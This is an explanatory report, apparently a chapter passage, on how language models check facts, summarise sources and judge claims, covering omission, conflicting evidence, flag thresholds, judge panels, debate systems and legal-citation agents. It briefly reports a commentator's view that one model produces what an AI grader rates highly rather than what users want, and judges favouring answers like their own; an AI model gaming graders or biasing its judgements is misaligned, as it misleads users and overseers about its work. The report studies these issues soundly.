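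Some earlier audits found higher error rates in cited answers. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello cite a 2023 study by Liu, Zhang and Liang, in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements generated by AI search engines. They also cite a 2025 audit by Venkit and colleagues of "deep research" systems, which search many sources to write a long report. Citation accuracy in that audit ranged from 40% to 80%. The audits used different systems, questions and counting rules, so the video audit's lower error rates don't show that videos are safer sources.

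### When the model disbelieves its source

If models add details from their training data, they might also change facts that conflict with that data. A summary that corrects a document without marking the change would be a problem for anyone who needs to know what the document states, such as a fact-checker reading a false claim.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, tested this on a simpler task than summarising. They gave nine open models short lists of facts, each fact with a subject, a relation and an object, and asked them to express each list in one or a few sentences. The facts were about Czech and Slovak people, places and events. Each list also had a false version, with names or dates swapped for others of the same kind, and a fictional version, with invented names or dates. The models wrote in English, Czech,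 Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

Some models corrected errors in their sources. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout gave the correct year, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not yet been born.

Such cases had little effect on the averages. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 rated the sentences for faithfulness from 1 to 5, and its ratings averaged 4.49 for true inputs and 4.44 for false ones. Telling the models to treat the input as authoritative made almost no difference.

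Even this small drop may come from the judge, Kimi. Kochelka and colleagues rated 648 of the outputs themselves, and Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true inputs but by only 0.16 for false ones. That difference of 0.19 points is almost four times the drop measured with Kimi. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the drop was 0.18 points. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they could have concluded that disbelief clearly makes models less faithful. They preferred Kimi because its scores matched human ratings much better on outputs that they had not used to tune the judges' prompt. The weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.71 for Kimi and 0.35 for DeepSeek.

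The models may also have failed to recognise many of the false inputs. The best model sorted inputs into true, false and fictional with 54% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. Kochelka and colleagues therefore regrouped the outputs by how each model had classified the inputs. The large models' scores hardly differed between these groups, and the medium-sized models scored slightly higher on inputs they had classified as false. Only the small models scored clearly lower on those inputs, at 3.44 compared with 3.88 for inputs they had classified as true.

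Language mattered far more for these small models. Their average score fell from 4.70 in English to 1.43 in Upper Sorbian, partly because the judge marked them down for writing in the wrong language. The large models' average fell only from 4.97 to 4.85. Disbelief could still matter more in real summaries, because a document gives a summariser more opportunities to make mistakes than a list of at most nine facts.

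### Omission, emphasis and lost qualifications

A summary can pass every check for unsupported content and still mislead by omission. For example, Department for Work and Pensions figures show that 15.5% of people on Universal Credit in January 2026 were foreign nationals, and that this share had been falling since June 2024. A summary that reported only the 15.5% would be faithful to the source, and a checker that compares each sentence with the source would not detect the omission.

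Leaderboards that count only unsupported content can reward summaries that leave things out. A model that copied one sentence from each article would probably get a very low hallucination rate from HHEM. FACTS Grounding guards against this by requiring a comprehensive answer, but readers can't tell from its single score whether a model invents things or leaves them out.

Omission is easy to define when a text is supposed to include everything. In the test with Czech and Slovak facts, Kimi flagged omissions in fewer than 1% of the large models' outputs and 7% to 10% of the small models'. A summary has to leave out most of its source, so an omission is an error only if the missing point matters to the reader. A drug's side effects may deserve one sentence in a news story and most of the space in a note to a doctor.

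Coverage scores are meant to measure omissions. The Bengali summaries averaged 6.4 out of 10 for coverage, their lowest mark on any of the four qualities the judges rated. GPT-5.2 and Claude were only 0.2 points apart on coverage, compared with 1.8 on faithfulness. But readers can't tell from a score of 6.4 what is missing, and two judges can give similar scores while objecting to different omissions.

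Emphasis is even harder to check one sentence at a time. A summary of a clinical trial might give three sentences to a minor benefit and half a sentence to the main result, which was negative, and every sentence could still be accurate. To notice the imbalance, a checker has to compare the whole summary with the whole source and have some idea of the source's main point.

Dropping a source's qualifications falls between omission and outright error. Suppose a video reports that some people in a small trial slept better after taking magnesium, and an answer cites it for the claim that magnesium improves sleep. The answer drops "some people" and "a small trial", turning a tentative result into general advice, though it invents no name or number. A strict judge would call the claim overstated, while a lenient one might accept it as a fair summary. Most of the medical claims that GPT-5.2 rejected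 were in this category. Whether the video audit's error rate for medical answers looks low or worrying therefore depends largely on how one judges such claims.

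## Weighing conflicting evidence and competing goals

Suppose one small trial finds that magnesium helps some people sleep and a larger trial finds no effect. To judge the claim that magnesium improves sleep, a checker has to decide how much weight to give each trial. It also has to decide whether passing a false claim would be worse than flagging a true one. It can't learn that from trials of magnesium, so even a model that weighs the trials well may need someone to tell it which mistake is worse.

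### When sources disagree

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models web pages that took opposite sides on contested questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. How persuasive a page was to the models of the time depended mostly on its relevance to the question. Features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect.

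One remedy is to tell the model which sources to prefer. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) presents a fact-checking system that first lists the primary sources that could settle a claim, ranked by authority rather than popularity. The professionals interviewed by Warren and colleagues work similarly. Eldifrawi and colleagues found that removing this step did not significantly change accuracy or F1, but they kept it because they expect it to make the evidence more reliable.

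The publisher of a primary source can also have an interest in the outcome. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite Donald Trump's 2025 claim that the Biden administration had spent millions on making mice transgender. News outlets reported that the claim was false. The researchers say that spending records on the White House website support it, and they treat the website as the less biased source, but Trump's own administration ran the website at the time. Ranking sources by their closeness to the original data does not account for the publisher's interest.

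Sources may also disagree because they date from different times. By October 2020, a laboratory study had suggested that the drug ivermectin might work against the coronavirus, but there was little evidence from patients. AVeriTeC's annotators labelled the claim that it was a treatment "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Trials in 2021 and 2022 found no meaningful benefit, and three models that had this later evidence labelled the claim false. Whoever sets up a checker has to decide whether it should assess a claim by what people could know at the time, as the annotators did, or by whether it is true given what has been learned since, as the models did.

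Models can disagree about how much the same evidence proves. One claim in the CAAFC study was that Canadian living standards fell in 2023 and that people were worse off at the end of the last government than at the beginning. The evidence was that GDP per person had fallen for six quarters in a row. Google's Gemma accepted the claim. An OpenAI model called it unverifiable because the claim did not specify a period or a measure of living standards. The stricter answer seems better, since six quarters do not cover a government's whole term.

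Many tests avoid conflicts between sources. For the trivia questions in Google's FACTS benchmarks, annotators had to reject an answer if they found both supporting and contradicting information online, according to Cheng and colleagues. Eldifrawi and colleagues merged AVeriTeC's "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence" labels into an "unverifiable" label. A system can then score full marks without recognising that the evidence conflicts. "Conflicting evidence" was one of the verdicts AVeriTeC's competitors found hardest.

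### Choosing between two pieces of evidence

The CAAFC study reports almost perfect agreement between models and people about which evidence is better. The researchers gave three open models evidence from Google's AI search and found about 375 claims on which all three contradicted the dataset's label. For 100 of these, three master's students compared Google's evidence with the dataset's, without knowing which was which. One piece supported the claim and the other refuted it. The students chose the better piece and then judged the claim using only that piece.

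The evidence that most students preferred matched the models' choice with a kappa of 0.979, and their verdicts matched with a kappa of 0.946. If the answers were split about evenly, the students and models disagreed about the evidence for roughly one claim in 100 and about the verdict for roughly three in 100.

This task was much easier than open fact-checking because someone had already done the searching and reduced the evidence to two opposing pieces. The students could not answer that both were weak or that the truth lay in between, so their choice of evidence more or less determined the verdict. The sample also left out every claim on which the three models disagreed with one another. Both students and models were told to favour recent and complete evidence, which usually meant Google's. The high kappas show that people and models apply this rule in the same way, but the rule could still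 lead to the wrong verdict.

One of the study's examples suggests that newer evidence can add context and still lead models to the wrong verdict. The claim was that the US Surgeon General had previously said masks were not effective in preventing the public from catching the coronavirus. AVeriTeC labels it true. Google's newer evidence showed that officials had discouraged the public from wearing masks early in 2020 and later reversed their advice, and all three models then called the claim false. But the later reversal does not change what the Surgeon General had said, and he had tweeted almost exactly those words in February 2020.

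Broader evidence can also be irrelevant. Another claim, which named no company, was that net interest expense had risen by 1.0% in 2018. The dataset's evidence was a cruise operator's accounts, which show a rise from $267.8 million to $270.4 million. Google's summary was about the US government's interest payments and could not settle the claim. In 63 cases of this kind, most or all of the models preferred the dataset's evidence.

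Eldifrawi and colleagues removed the disputed claims from the datasets and measured accuracy again. On AVeriTeC it rose from 78% to 88%. The removal alone could explain this gain, without any improvement in the system. At 78%, the system got 390 of the 500 claims right, and if all 57 removed claims were among its errors, it would have 390 right out of 443, which is 88%. The researchers acknowledge that using the same models to find faulty labels and to check claims could be circular, so they asked the students to review a sample.

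### Real studies behind false health claims

Some false health claims are persuasive because they cite a real study. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) tested models on 84 claims that misrepresent the study they cite. Expert reviewers for the fact-checking site HealthFeedback had already explained what was wrong with each one. The models could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information". The table shows how often they gave the right answer, "incorrect".

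| Model | From memory | With the study, short prompt | With the study, detailed prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 32.5% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 39.7% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 19.8% | 44.6% |

All three models rejected fewer false claims when given the study. A real study on the same subject may make a claim look better supported than it is. Training data may also have helped the models, because it could have included HealthFeedback's public reviews. The detailed prompt, with explicit fact-checking instructions, recovered much of the loss. But every claim in the test was false, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would score 100%. The results therefore cannot show whether the detailed prompt made the models better at checking claims or only more likely to answer "incorrect".

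Ghafoor and colleagues then compared the models' reasoning with the experts'. They broke each explanation into lines of argument that led from the study's findings to a named fallacy, such as hasty generalisation. A line matched the expert's if it named the same fallacy and made similar points. The researchers also accepted a line that did not match if the study supported it and it was relevant and sufficient to reject the claim.

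| Model | Lines of argument | Matched the expert | Different but valid | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 158 | 19% | 63% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 127 | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 12% | 75% | 13% |

These figures cover only explanations that reached the right verdict, which is why Claude does well here despite missing more than half of the false claims. In one case, about the drug hydroxychloroquine, the expert objected only to a hasty generalisation. The model made the same objection and also fairly criticised the claim for leaving out relevant evidence.

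The reported share of valid arguments is probably too high. The same three models wrote the arguments and judged whether they were relevant and sufficient, so the models were partly judging their own work. One of the paper's authors, who could see which model had written each argument, also rechecked the arguments that had failed the automatic test for support. For Qwen, this raised the share counted as supported from 50% to 81%.

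Ghafoor and colleagues conclude that models can help explain verdicts but that people should make the final judgement. The best evidence for this is the models' verdicts, since even the best model accepted or failed to decide on a quarter of the false claims. The mismatch between the models' reasoning and the experts' explanations is weaker evidence, because a model can have good reasons for rejecting a claim that differ from an expert's.

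### When to flag a claim

A checker that has weighed the evidence still has to decide how much doubt justifies a flag. Let p be the probability that a claim is wrong, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because the flag is a false alarm if the claim is right. Passing it has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

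pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a claim is 1 / (1 + 9), or a 10% chance that it is wrong. A hospital checking a leaflet on drug doses might choose a ratio like this. A news organisation about to accuse a politician of lying might consider a false alarm four times as bad as a miss, which gives a threshold of 80%. If both give a claim a 20% chance of being wrong, the hospital should flag it and the news organisation should not.

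A model can estimate p, but the rule works only if the estimate is well calibrated. The evidence doesn't determine F and M, so someone has to set them.

A checker can also abstain, but then somebody has to look into the claim or do without a verdict. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 9 for a miss and 0.5 for an abstention. To minimize the expected penalty, the checker should pass the claim when p, the probability that the claim is wrong, is below 0.5 / 9 (about 6%), flag it when p is above 50%, and abstain in between.

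Developers often decide how to weigh missed errors against false alarms without saying so. When Cheng and colleagues reworded GPT-5's prompt for judging FACTS Grounding responses, the model caught 27 more errors in their test but raised 51 more false alarms. The new prompt is better if a missed error does more than 51/27, or about 1.9, times as much harm as a false alarm.

That ratio depends on how common errors are. In the earlier example with only 50 ungrounded responses in 1,000, the revised prompt would catch about 20 more errors than the original and raise about 192 more false alarms. It would then be worth using only if a miss did at least 9.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. A user who considers a miss nine times as harmful should therefore prefer the original prompt, although the revised one is better on the test set. Macro F1, the score used to choose the prompt, does not reflect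 how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### Hedging and evasive answers

Models face a similar choice when answering questions, because they can decline if unsure. The table shows how four OpenAI models answered FACTS trivia questions from memory. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the other published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 13.3% |
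| o3 | 57.0% | 41.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.6% |
| o4-mini | 20.4% | 69.1% | 10.5% |

The older o3 has higher accuracy than GPT-5 because it guesses more. GPT-5 gave 1.3 fewer right answers per hundred questions but 10.1 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns none, GPT-5 scores higher as long as a wrong answer loses more than 1.3/10.1, or about 0.13 points. Cheng and colleagues also report an F1 score that combines overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions, on which GPT-5 scores 59.7 and o3 scores 57.6. The contrast is much greater between the two small models, where o4-mini was right slightly more often than GPT-5 mini but wrong four times as often.

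More caution isn't always better. When the models could search the web, Claude 4.5 Opus declined to answer 16.9% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro only 4.4%. Claude gave 1.9 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 10.6 fewer right ones. Under the same scoring, Claude is preferable only if a wrong answer loses more than about 5.6 points. A penalty that large might be appropriate for medical questions but probably not for pub quizzes.

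Completeness can conflict with caution within a single answer too. In the FACTS test on images, annotators list the essential facts for each question, and an answer passes only if it covers these facts and contradicts nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8%. For GPT-5, the figures were 59.9% and 64.7%. Gemini tended to include more of the essential facts and GPT-5 tended to make fewer false statements, but their overall scores were close, at 46.9% and 44.1%.

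The pass rule can be harsh because it treats any contradiction as a failure. One answer described a mural of the alphabet and covered all four essential facts, but it failed because it called the artist's small black signature white. The annotators had marked the signature as non-essential. A reader who wanted to know what the mural looks like would probably have been satisfied.

FACTS Grounding counts a response as inaccurate if it does not properly address the request, so a model cannot get a high score by being vague. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model might reply only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The company's financial report supports this reply, but the reply does not tell the user what the challenges were.

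But the rule also penalizes a vague response as heavily as one that invents a reason for the fall in revenue. An investor would normally prefer the vague response, because it shows that the question is still open. The rule suits a leaderboard meant to reward useful answers. A company that uses the same score to choose a model for medical or legal summaries is accepting that an unhelpful answer is as bad as a false one.

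### Inferring the costs from instructions

Someone still has to tell the model how much worse one kind of error is than the other. If a pharmacist asks a model to check a leaflet before printing, current models can probably infer that missing a wrong dose is worse than raising an unnecessary query. But the model can't tell from the request whether it is five times as bad or fifty times, and the threshold for raising a query is 17% in the first case and 2% in the second.

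Developers don't claim that models should settle every such question alone. OpenAI says in its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model fills routine gaps in instructions from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for input on consequential decisions. Judging how much harm a missed error in a medical leaflet could do seems to be one of those decisions.

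Newer models are not necessarily better at this. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match the user's intent. This is one commentator's impression, not a controlled test.

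The person who writes the instructions may not be the one most affected by the model's mistakes. A publisher pays for the time that editors spend on false alarms, whereas readers suffer most from the errors that get through. Even if a model inferred the publisher's preferences perfectly, its decisions would still put the publisher's interests ahead of the readers'.

### Choosing between research proposals

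*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on picking the better of two proposals for AI safety research. No outside fact settles the answer, and researchers have to balance several goals, weighing matters such as how important the problem is and whether the proposed method is likely to work. The task tests whether a model can reproduce the way experts make these trade-offs, not whether it can check facts.

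Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers' preferences initially agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time.

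The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points. Most other leading models were close to 50%. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If both figures come from the same setup, it must have got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, far fewer than expected from guessing.

The likely reason is that the models focused on how well each proposal answered its question, which described a research problem. Both researchers and models had been told not to do this. The question still seemed to drive 42% of the models' justifications when both proposals answered the same one, compared with 5% when the questions differed. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. That is only about three pairs, but it suggests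 that hiding a distracting goal worked better than telling the models to ignore it.

Examples of the researchers' preferences improved some models' scores but not others', and the models often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as learning which techniques a particular researcher liked. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with the experts.

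Models may do better when people have set the goal, because the models can then test their choices against a fixed score. TASTE instead has them predict what a group of people would value.

A mismatch with experts doesn't prove that a model has chosen badly. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compared the directions models chose for a project with those the project's authors had proposed, without treating the authors' choices as correct. The differences mostly persisted when the prompt changed, and different models shared some of them. Models often favoured scaling up or generalising the existing work, for example. They therefore seem to have preferences of their own, which a user may not notice or share.

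Training can bring a model closer to a particular person's preferences. *TIGER* (2026) trained copies of a Qwen model on different raters' judgements of research ideas. The copy trained on one PhD researcher's ratings predicted that researcher's choices 77% of the time, compared with 75% for a copy trained on a second PhD researcher's ratings. For the second researcher's choices, the figures were 80% for the copy trained on their own ratings and 75% for the copy trained on the first researcher's. Copies trained on language models' ratings predicted the two researchers' choices only 46% to 67% of the time. A newsroom could perhaps train a checker in the same way to weigh false alarms against misses as its editors would, but the editors would have to supply the ratings.

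## Systems that combine several checks

If one checker accepts a false claim, another may still reject it. Developers combine checks in many ways, from having a model check its own draft to combining the votes of several models. An additional check helps only if it catches errors that the earlier checks missed, and language models often miss the same errors.

### Questioning a draft

In Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta published in 2023, a language model drafts an answer to a user's question, then writes questions that would test the facts in the draft. It answers these questions without seeing the draft, so it is less likely to repeat the draft's mistakes. It then compares the new answers with the draft and revises the draft where they conflict. In one of the paper's examples, a model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but correctly answers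 Chicago when asked separately where she was born.

RARR, which Gao and colleagues published in 2022, starts with text that any model has already written. It also turns the text into questions, but it searches the web for the answers. A model then decides whether each piece of evidence disagrees with the text. If it does, the system edits the text, changing as little as possible. It returns the revised text with the evidence.

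Neither design needs a person while it runs. Chain-of-Verification relies on the model's memory, so it cannot correct an error that the model makes every time. RARR can correct such an error if its search finds a good source. Both leave a false statement in place if none of their questions covers it.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three checkers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

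0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, and nine such checkers would reach 98%. All three checkers agree on 52% of claims, and they are right on 98.5% of those (0.512 / 0.520).

All of this depends on the checkers making their mistakes independently. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single checker, and adding more checkers like them doesn't help. They also agree on every claim, so their agreement can't be used to tell which verdicts are more likely to be right.

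### How often models make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how independent real judges are, using a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two of the four datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The table compares the accuracy of the panel's majority vote with that of its most accurate member and with the accuracy Kohli predicted for judges whose mistakes were independent.

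| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing between two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A formula from survey statistics converts the overlap in mistakes into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, then

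effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the MNLI pairs, the correlation between judges (φ) was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts.

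People often disagreed about these pairs too. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 annotators, but at least 80 annotators agreed on only 179 pairs. Some of the panel's shared errors may therefore be readings that many people would accept. This doesn't explain most of the overlap, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 clearer pairs. They were worth only 2.0 on the chatbot answers, where the right choice did not depend on a poll of annotators.

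Panels are still useful when there is no labeled data to show which judge is best, because a vote avoids the risk of picking a poor one. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the MNLI pairs, and the panel beat that average by more than four points. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller models outperformed a single large judge.

In other tests, too, a majority vote did no better than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote also failed to beat the best single judge in tests of FaithJudge, the method in which a judge sees annotated summaries of the same article.

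At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one. No method of choosing among their answers could score higher than that. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) calculates this upper limit for 67 models and finds that it depends on the form of the question. On a set of hard science questions, at least one model almost always picked the right option from a list, but when the models had to write the answers themselves, they sometimes all failed on the same question. A checker chooses from a short list of verdicts, so the limit will usually be high and the difficulty is knowing which model to believe.

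*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

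### Pairing models from different families

Choosing a checker from another model family is a common precaution. Its value depends on how many false claims both checkers accept, since nothing alerts anyone to those. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ the correlation between these errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share that both accept as

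p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% will. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 but using checkers that each accept 15% of false claims reduces it to 6.8%. Using more accurate checkers can therefore help more than using checkers whose errors are less correlated.

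Gorbett and colleagues measured this with 15 open models, using probes to read each model's verdicts from its activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

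### Judges and their own answers

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve high ratings. *UDA* (2025) compares each judge's ratings of its own answers with other judges' ratings of them. On a set of chatbot prompts called ArenaHard, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges rated their own answers lower than the other judges did. The comparison uses the other judges as the standard, although they may be biased too.

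Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They scored each model against a judge's answers and then against the correct ones. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, in some cases most of all for models from the same company. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. For the same reason, it marks down a stronger model on questions that the model answers correctly and the judge does not.

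Shared mistakes were enough to produce the bias in this test, so no judge had to recognise or prefer its own style. Hiding which model wrote an answer would therefore not remove the bias. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error for each pair of judge and model on data with known answers, which normally come from human labels.

### Debate from assigned positions

Debate can produce disagreement even among copies of one model. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, noticed that a model told that a summary is unfaithful can often explain what is wrong with it, even if it would otherwise have missed the error. Their system, MADISSE, uses this to check a summary against its source document and return a verdict with an explanation.

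Four copies of a model debate whether a summary is faithful. Two start from the position that it is and two from the position that it is not, regardless of the truth. In each of up to three rounds, every copy reads the others' arguments, replies to them and gives its current verdict. The debate stops early if all four agree. If they still disagree after the last round, several language-model adjudicators read the final arguments in different orders and decide by majority. A larger version runs three separate debates and combines the verdicts, so that a bad argument in one debate can't influence the others.

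The table gives the balanced accuracy of Llama 3 70B on four sets of summaries. In the last row, all the debaters from the three debates vote together.

| Method | Meetings | Interviews | CNN news | BBC news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One verdict | 68.2% | 56.2% | 60.2% | 68.1% |
| Majority of repeated verdicts | 69.1% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 68.9% |
| Debate without assigned positions | 69.1% | 63.1% | 60.3% | 70.2% |
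| MADISSE | 75.1% | 66.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% |
| MADISSE, three debates | 78.1% | 69.3% | 69.1% | 73.6% |

Debate alone did little better than asking the same model several times. Assigning positions added 3.5 to 6.6 points, probably because at least two copies had to look for an error in every summary. This requirement also makes them flag faithful summaries, and Koupaee and colleagues report that false alarms rose as missed errors fell. Where few summaries contain errors, many of the extra flags would be wrong. A debate also takes many more model calls than a single verdict.

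Both sides of a debate can have a good case when a summary is ambiguous, which Koupaee and colleagues define as having two reasonable readings that lead to opposite verdicts. They distinguish 16 types of ambiguity, grouped by whether the problem comes from an unstated inference, the meaning of the words or the loss of context. One ambiguous summary said that Angela Merkel had spoken "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The source does not support this if it means that Trump commented on both subjects, but does if it means that she spoke after his comments on climate change and after Brexit.

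Professional linguists annotated 770 sentences from the meeting summaries, and two experts settled the final labels. They found 131 ambiguous sentences, or 17%. In VeriGray, the dataset with a separate label for outside knowledge, annotators called fewer than 1% of sentences ambiguous. The two datasets use different texts and define ambiguity differently. Koupaee and colleagues' definition includes unstated inferences, some of which VeriGray would probably label Out-Dependent.

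The arguments from a debate can help a model spot ambiguous sentences. Llama 3 70B identified them with a balanced accuracy of 59.3% when given only the list of ambiguity types, and 71.4% when it could also read the debate. Asking the model for a verdict 41 times and treating a close split as a sign of ambiguity scored 52.0%, barely better than guessing. A model can evidently give the same verdict repeatedly on a sentence that people could read in two ways. When the researchers removed the sentences people had marked as ambiguous, every method agreed more closely with the human labels.

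### Agents that check legal citations

An agent chooses which source to search or open next. Legal citations are a good test for agents because each one refers to a particular document, and often to a particular page. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, June 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,300 short excerpts. Of these, 1,000 come from briefs that lawyers filed in US appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers planted errors in half of those 1,000. The other 300 are statements by language models of what a court had decided. The researchers looked up the cases and found that only 42 of these statements were correct.

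The agent receives an excerpt and returns the passages it classifies as wrong. It can look up a citation in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, or search CourtListener and the web. It can also open an opinion, search its text, read selected lines, take notes and reason. After each action, it updates a record that marks every citation, quotation and ruling as correct, hallucinated or pending. It can take up to 30 actions per excerpt.

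Liu and colleagues ran this agent with five models, of which GPT-5 did best. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Opus 4.8 and similar access to the web and CourtListener. The table shows the share of each kind of error in the test set that each of the two systems found.

| Error | Example | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case does not exist | "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" | 100% | 93.5% |
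| Name and citation don't match | *Boone v. Vinson*, with the citation for *Cinel v. Connick* | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 511 instead of 514 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | "resides within those exclusions" for "falls within those carve-outs" | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated ruling | A ruling about particular rules becomes one about "any private policies" | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Overall, the GPT-5 agent had a recall of 84.4%, compared with 62.8% for Claude Code. But Claude Code had higher precision, with 76.1% of its flags correct, compared with 40.8% for the GPT-5 agent. Claude Code also had a higher F1 score, 68.8% against 55.0%. The systems differ in both the model and the way the agent works, so the results don't show which explains the difference.

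The published rates imply that the test set contained about 314 errors. GPT-5 found about 265 of them and raised roughly 385 false alarms, while Claude Code found about 197 and raised roughly 60. GPT-5 thus caught 68 more errors but raised about 325 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed error does almost five times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true for lawyers, because a judge can fine them for citing an invented case. Errors are rarer in real briefs, so a smaller share of either system's flags would be right.

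The tools greatly improved GPT-5's recall, which was 58.2% without them, and slightly improved its precision. Some weaker models raised more false alarms with the tools. Precision fell from 25.3% to 16.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 45.9% to 28.9% for Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open model.

Missing documents partly explain these false alarms. The test set contained 132 correct citations for which CourtListener returned no match. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them, apparently treating a failed lookup as evidence that the case did not exist. GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code about 11%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 through other sources, for example by finding another court document that cited the same case, and left 33 undecided. Claude Code often searched for the content of the opinion instead, which can show that the case exists without showing that the citation is right.

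Page numbers were harder still. Many come from the printed editions of commercial publishers, and for many cases only the subscription databases Westlaw and LexisNexis have them. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. This helps explain the poor results on wrong pages, and a better model working from the same opinions would have the same problem.

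GPT-5 could probably have found more errors with more actions. It reached its limit of 30 actions on 29.5% of the excerpts, and 36.7% of the errors it missed were ones it had not finished checking by then. It also wasted actions by repeating searches that had already failed.

The GPT-5 agent also found more than ten mistakes by the original lawyers, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and Liu and colleagues corrected the labels. They looked for such mistakes only among GPT-5's flags, so the corrections may favour GPT-5, but its precision was still far below Claude Code's.

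### What a program can settle

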